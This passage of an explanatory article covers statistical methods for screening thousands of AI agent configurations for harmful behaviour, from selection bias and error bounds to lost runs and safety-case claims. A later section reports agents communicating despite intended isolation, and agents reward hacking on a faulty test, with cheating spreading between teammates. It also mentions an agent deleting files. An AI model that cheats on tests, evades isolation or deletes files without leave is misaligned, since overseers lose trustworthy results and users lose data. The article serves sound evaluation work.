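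Much of this difference comes from the number of answers. Eight versions produce 512 answers if each answers 64 questions, but only 64 if each answers eight. The extra answers alone would reduce the bias by a factor of about 2.8, so sharing the questions accounts for at most a further factor of about two. A team that pays for runs and has plenty of tasks should expect a smaller benefit from sharing than the published figures suggest.

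Viakhirev and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the bias that does not depend on the shape of the noise. For M candidates with independent noise, it is

√((M − 1)/(2M)) × √V,

where V is the sum of the variances of the M scores. For the 50 risky configurations with 100 runs each, the limit is 23 points, about twice the actual bias of 10. For all 6,000 configurations after 20 runs each, it is more than 200 points, which is useless for a percentage. The limit is helpful for a shortlist but not for a large grid.

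Adaptive procedures can also bias estimates downwards. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, show that the bias of a given candidate's average is

−Cov(average, number of runs)/(expected number of runs).

If candidates with high early results get more runs, the covariance is positive and the average is too low. In the illustration, the ordinary configurations that drop out have an average measured rate of 1.9%, because those whose early results are high by chance stay in. A table of the eliminated configurations would therefore understate their risk. The average over all ordinary configurations, with screening and follow-up runs pooled, is 2.2% instead of 3%.

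Stopping as soon as something bad happens has the opposite effect. Suppose a tester runs a configuration until its first failure and reports one divided by the number of runs as the failure rate. The reported rate averages 26% if the true rate is 10%, and 4.7% if it is 1%, according to a formula that Shin and colleagues derive.

The remedy for all these biases is to keep the runs that choose a configuration separate from the runs that measure it. In the illustration, the team fixes the list of survivors after the screening round and estimates their failure rates only from the 100 follow-up runs. To report the failure rate of the configuration at the top of that list, the team needs another set of runs. With 400 new runs and a true rate of 30%, the 95% margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points.

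*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when an automatic search tunes prompts and the winner's score is reported on the same questions that chose it. The tests used 11 open-weight models, two search methods, and questions on mathematics and law. The reported scores averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value, depending on the subject and the search method. With randomly searched prompts on the law questions, they led to the wrong conclusion about whether the tuned prompt beat the default in 29 of 44 cases. But the reference value is for a weighted mixture of the shortlisted prompts rather than the winner alone, so part of the gap exists because the two numbers measure different things.

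New runs matter even more if the team invents configurations along the way, for instance by rewording prompts that have caused failures. Eckman and Henderson, in *Challenges in Applying Ranking and Selection after Search*, show that reusing results from such a search can violate a selection procedure's guarantee, because the earlier results determined which candidates exist. The team should finalize the prompts and the grid before starting the runs used for selection.

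### Pass/fail scores in small samples

Scores of 0 and 1 also cause a problem when the team reports its estimates. The usual margin of error for a failure rate p̂ after n runs is 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which is zero if none of the runs fail. In *Position*, a paper on small benchmarks for language models, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in simulations that such intervals are too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

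They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval instead. If every failure rate is equally likely beforehand, the true rate for a configuration with s failures in n runs has a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution. With no failures in 20 runs, both intervals reach about 16%. The two-stage screen in the illustration doesn't need a normal distribution, because its error rates come directly from the binomial formula.

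That formula still assumes independent runs, which repeated runs of the same task are not. Suppose a configuration always fails on 30% of tasks and never on the others. With 20 different tasks, it drops out of the screen 0.8% of the time. With five tasks run four times each, it drops out whenever the five don't include a task it fails, which happens 17% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the standard correction for groups of related questions gives unreliable confidence intervals in small samples. A team with a limited number of runs should therefore spread them over as many tasks as possible.

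Turning off a model's deliberate randomness does not guarantee identical results from repeated attempts at a task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on software repairs with three models and two scaffolds. A benchmark score based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the attempt. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero, which should make a model choose its most likely next word every time.

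Giving all configurations the same tasks makes comparisons fairer, but it also means that one unlucky draw affects the entire grid. Suppose the 50 risky configurations cause harm only on one kind of task, which makes up a tenth of the pool. A random set of 20 tasks has a 12% chance of containing none of that kind. If all configurations share such a set, the team misses all 50, whereas with separate random sets it would almost certainly find some of them. A team can avoid the problem by dividing the pool into kinds of task and drawing some from each.

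### Lost runs and changing conditions

Some runs produce no score because a service limits the number of requests, a machine crashes or the attempt reaches its time limit. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in a software benchmark for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble. Leaving out the missing runs is safe only if they would have failed as often as the others. Attempts that go wrong can also take longer and so reach the time limit more often, which means the missing runs may have been more likely to fail.

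The team can show how much the missing runs could matter by scoring them all as harmless, then all as harmful. If 10 of 100 runs are missing and 6 of the other 90 were harmful, the failure rate in that sample is between 6% and 16%. For the screen itself, the cautious choice is to repeat runs that ended for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a power cut. Runs that reached the time limit should count as possible failures until someone has read the transcript. Some configurations will still have somewhat more runs than others, but Zhao and Eckman's one-shot screening method allows for this, so the team need not discard results to even them out.

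The computers can also change the failure rate. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a difference of 6 percentage points on one benchmark between the setups with the most and the fewest resources, which is more than the 5 points the team wants to detect. If configurations with one scaffold all ran on the smaller machines, the procedure could select the wrong configuration with high statistical confidence, and more runs would not correct the error. The team should fix the resources for each run and assign runs to machines at random.

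A provider may also update a model while the test is in progress. If the team finishes one configuration before starting the next, some configurations will be tested on the old version and others on the new one. Going through the whole grid in rounds spreads the change evenly across configurations, but each average then mixes two versions, and it might be that neither is still in use. Where possible, the team should use a fixed version. Otherwise it can watch for updates by repeatedly testing one configuration known to be risky. If an update cut that configuration's failure rate from 30% to 15%, comparing 100 runs before the update with 100 after it would reveal the drop about 70% of the time.

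### Tasks that differ from deployment

A configuration's failure rate depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose an agent causes harm in half of its attempts to tidy a shared folder and never on other tasks. If such attempts make up 2% of the test but 20% of real use, it fails 1% of the time in the test and 10% in use. At a 1% failure rate, it would drop out of the 20-run screen 98% of the time. If the team has logs of real use, it can draw tasks in the same proportions and add runs for the kinds of task where harm would be worst. It should then report a separate failure rate for each kind.

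Faulty tasks can also hide risk. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used software benchmark, are broken. If 30% of the tasks in a risk test were broken in a way that made harm impossible, a configuration with a true failure rate of 30% would have a measured rate of only 21%. The screen would then miss about three of the 50 risky configurations instead of 0.4. The team can check for this by including a deliberately unsafe configuration, which should fail on every task that works.

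### When runs influence one another

All the guarantees assume that the runs of one configuration are independent of each other. For AI agents, independence depends partly on security. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about an incident during OpenAI's own tests. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Running agents in separate environments is therefore not enough to show that their results are independent.

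*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) showed how strongly agents can affect each other. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of the 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

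Such influence makes a set of runs much less informative. If any two of n runs have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

1 + (n − 1)ρ

times what it would be for independent runs. With 100 runs and a correlation of only 0.1, this factor is 10.9, so the 100 runs are worth about nine independent ones.

The search for a single winner is especially sensitive to correlation among one configuration's results, because each comparison with the best configuration can be allowed to go wrong only about once in 120,000 times. If such correlation doubles the variance without the team noticing, a in the error formula is effectively halved, and the error probability rises to about 1 in 490. The sum over 5,999 comparisons then exceeds 1, so it no longer guarantees anything. Correlation between different configurations, for example from shared tasks, is less of a problem, because the error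 probabilities can be added up even if the comparisons are not independent.

The team can start every run from a clean copy of the environment, block communication between runs and search the logs for signs of contact. It should also begin each run with a new agent. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figure was 39%. Removing the conversation therefore removed most of the influence, but the notes may still have carried some of it. To test for influence directly, the team can run some configurations both alone and alongside many others, and compare the failure rates.

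Testing agents in perfect isolation can miss risks that appear when they work in teams after release. An agent that misbehaves 7% of the time alone would survive the 20-run screen only 41% of the time, even if it nearly always misbehaved after seeing a teammate do so. Vaid recommends letting agents see the graded work of others during testing. When the product is a team of agents, the configuration should be the whole team, and each run should test one isolated team. Ten agents in one team count as one run because their results are not independent.

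### What a clean screen can support

Suppose the team runs each of the 6,000 configurations 20 times and sees no harm at all. If the runs are independent and the tasks are representative, it can say with 95% confidence that no configuration in the grid fails more than 14% of the time. A configuration above that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through 20 runs without a failure. No correction for the number of configurations is necessary, because the team makes this statement only if the worst configuration also has no failures. Stronger statements take more runs:

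| Highest failure rate in the grid, with 95% confidence | Runs per configuration without a failure | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 20 | 120,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 354,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 1.8 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 18 million |

It is much easier to put an upper bound on the average failure rate over the grid than on the maximum. With no harm in 120,000 runs, the average is below about 1 in 40,000, again with 95% confidence. This bound is useful if users choose configurations more or less at random, but of little use if they can pick the most dangerous prompt on purpose or if most of them use the same few configurations.

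A screen of this size will usually find some failures, and the team can then say less about the remaining configurations. In the two-stage illustration, about 5,240 configurations drop out with zero or one failure. For any single configuration chosen in advance, one failure in 20 runs gives an upper limit of about 22% on its failure rate. To make a statement about all the eliminated configurations together, the team has to correct for their number, which raises the limit to about 52%. A developer who said the screen had cleared these configurations would be claiming far more than the data support.

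The developer could instead write: "In tests of these 6,000 configurations on these tasks, with these model versions and this definition of harm, we found 50 that fail about 30% of the time. A configuration with that failure rate had a 99% chance of surviving our screen." The developer should also report the number of lost runs, how it kept runs separate, and the failure rate below which the screen would probably have missed a problem. The screen doesn't support claims about other models, later versions or combinations outside the grid. After fixing the 50, the developer would need new runs of the changed configurations before making claims about them.

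These limits matter because developers use such results in safety cases, documented arguments that a system is safe enough to release. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. A screen that finds no problems can support one step of the argument, the claim that frequent failures are unlikely under the tested conditions. For rare or deliberate harm, the developer needs other support, such as limits on what the agent can access, monitoring after release and the ability to undo its actions.

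A finding of harm needs much less statistical support. If a person reads the transcript and confirms that the agent deleted files it should have left alone, that one run shows the configuration can do this. The developer needs more runs only to estimate how often it happens and to find which part of the configuration causes it.
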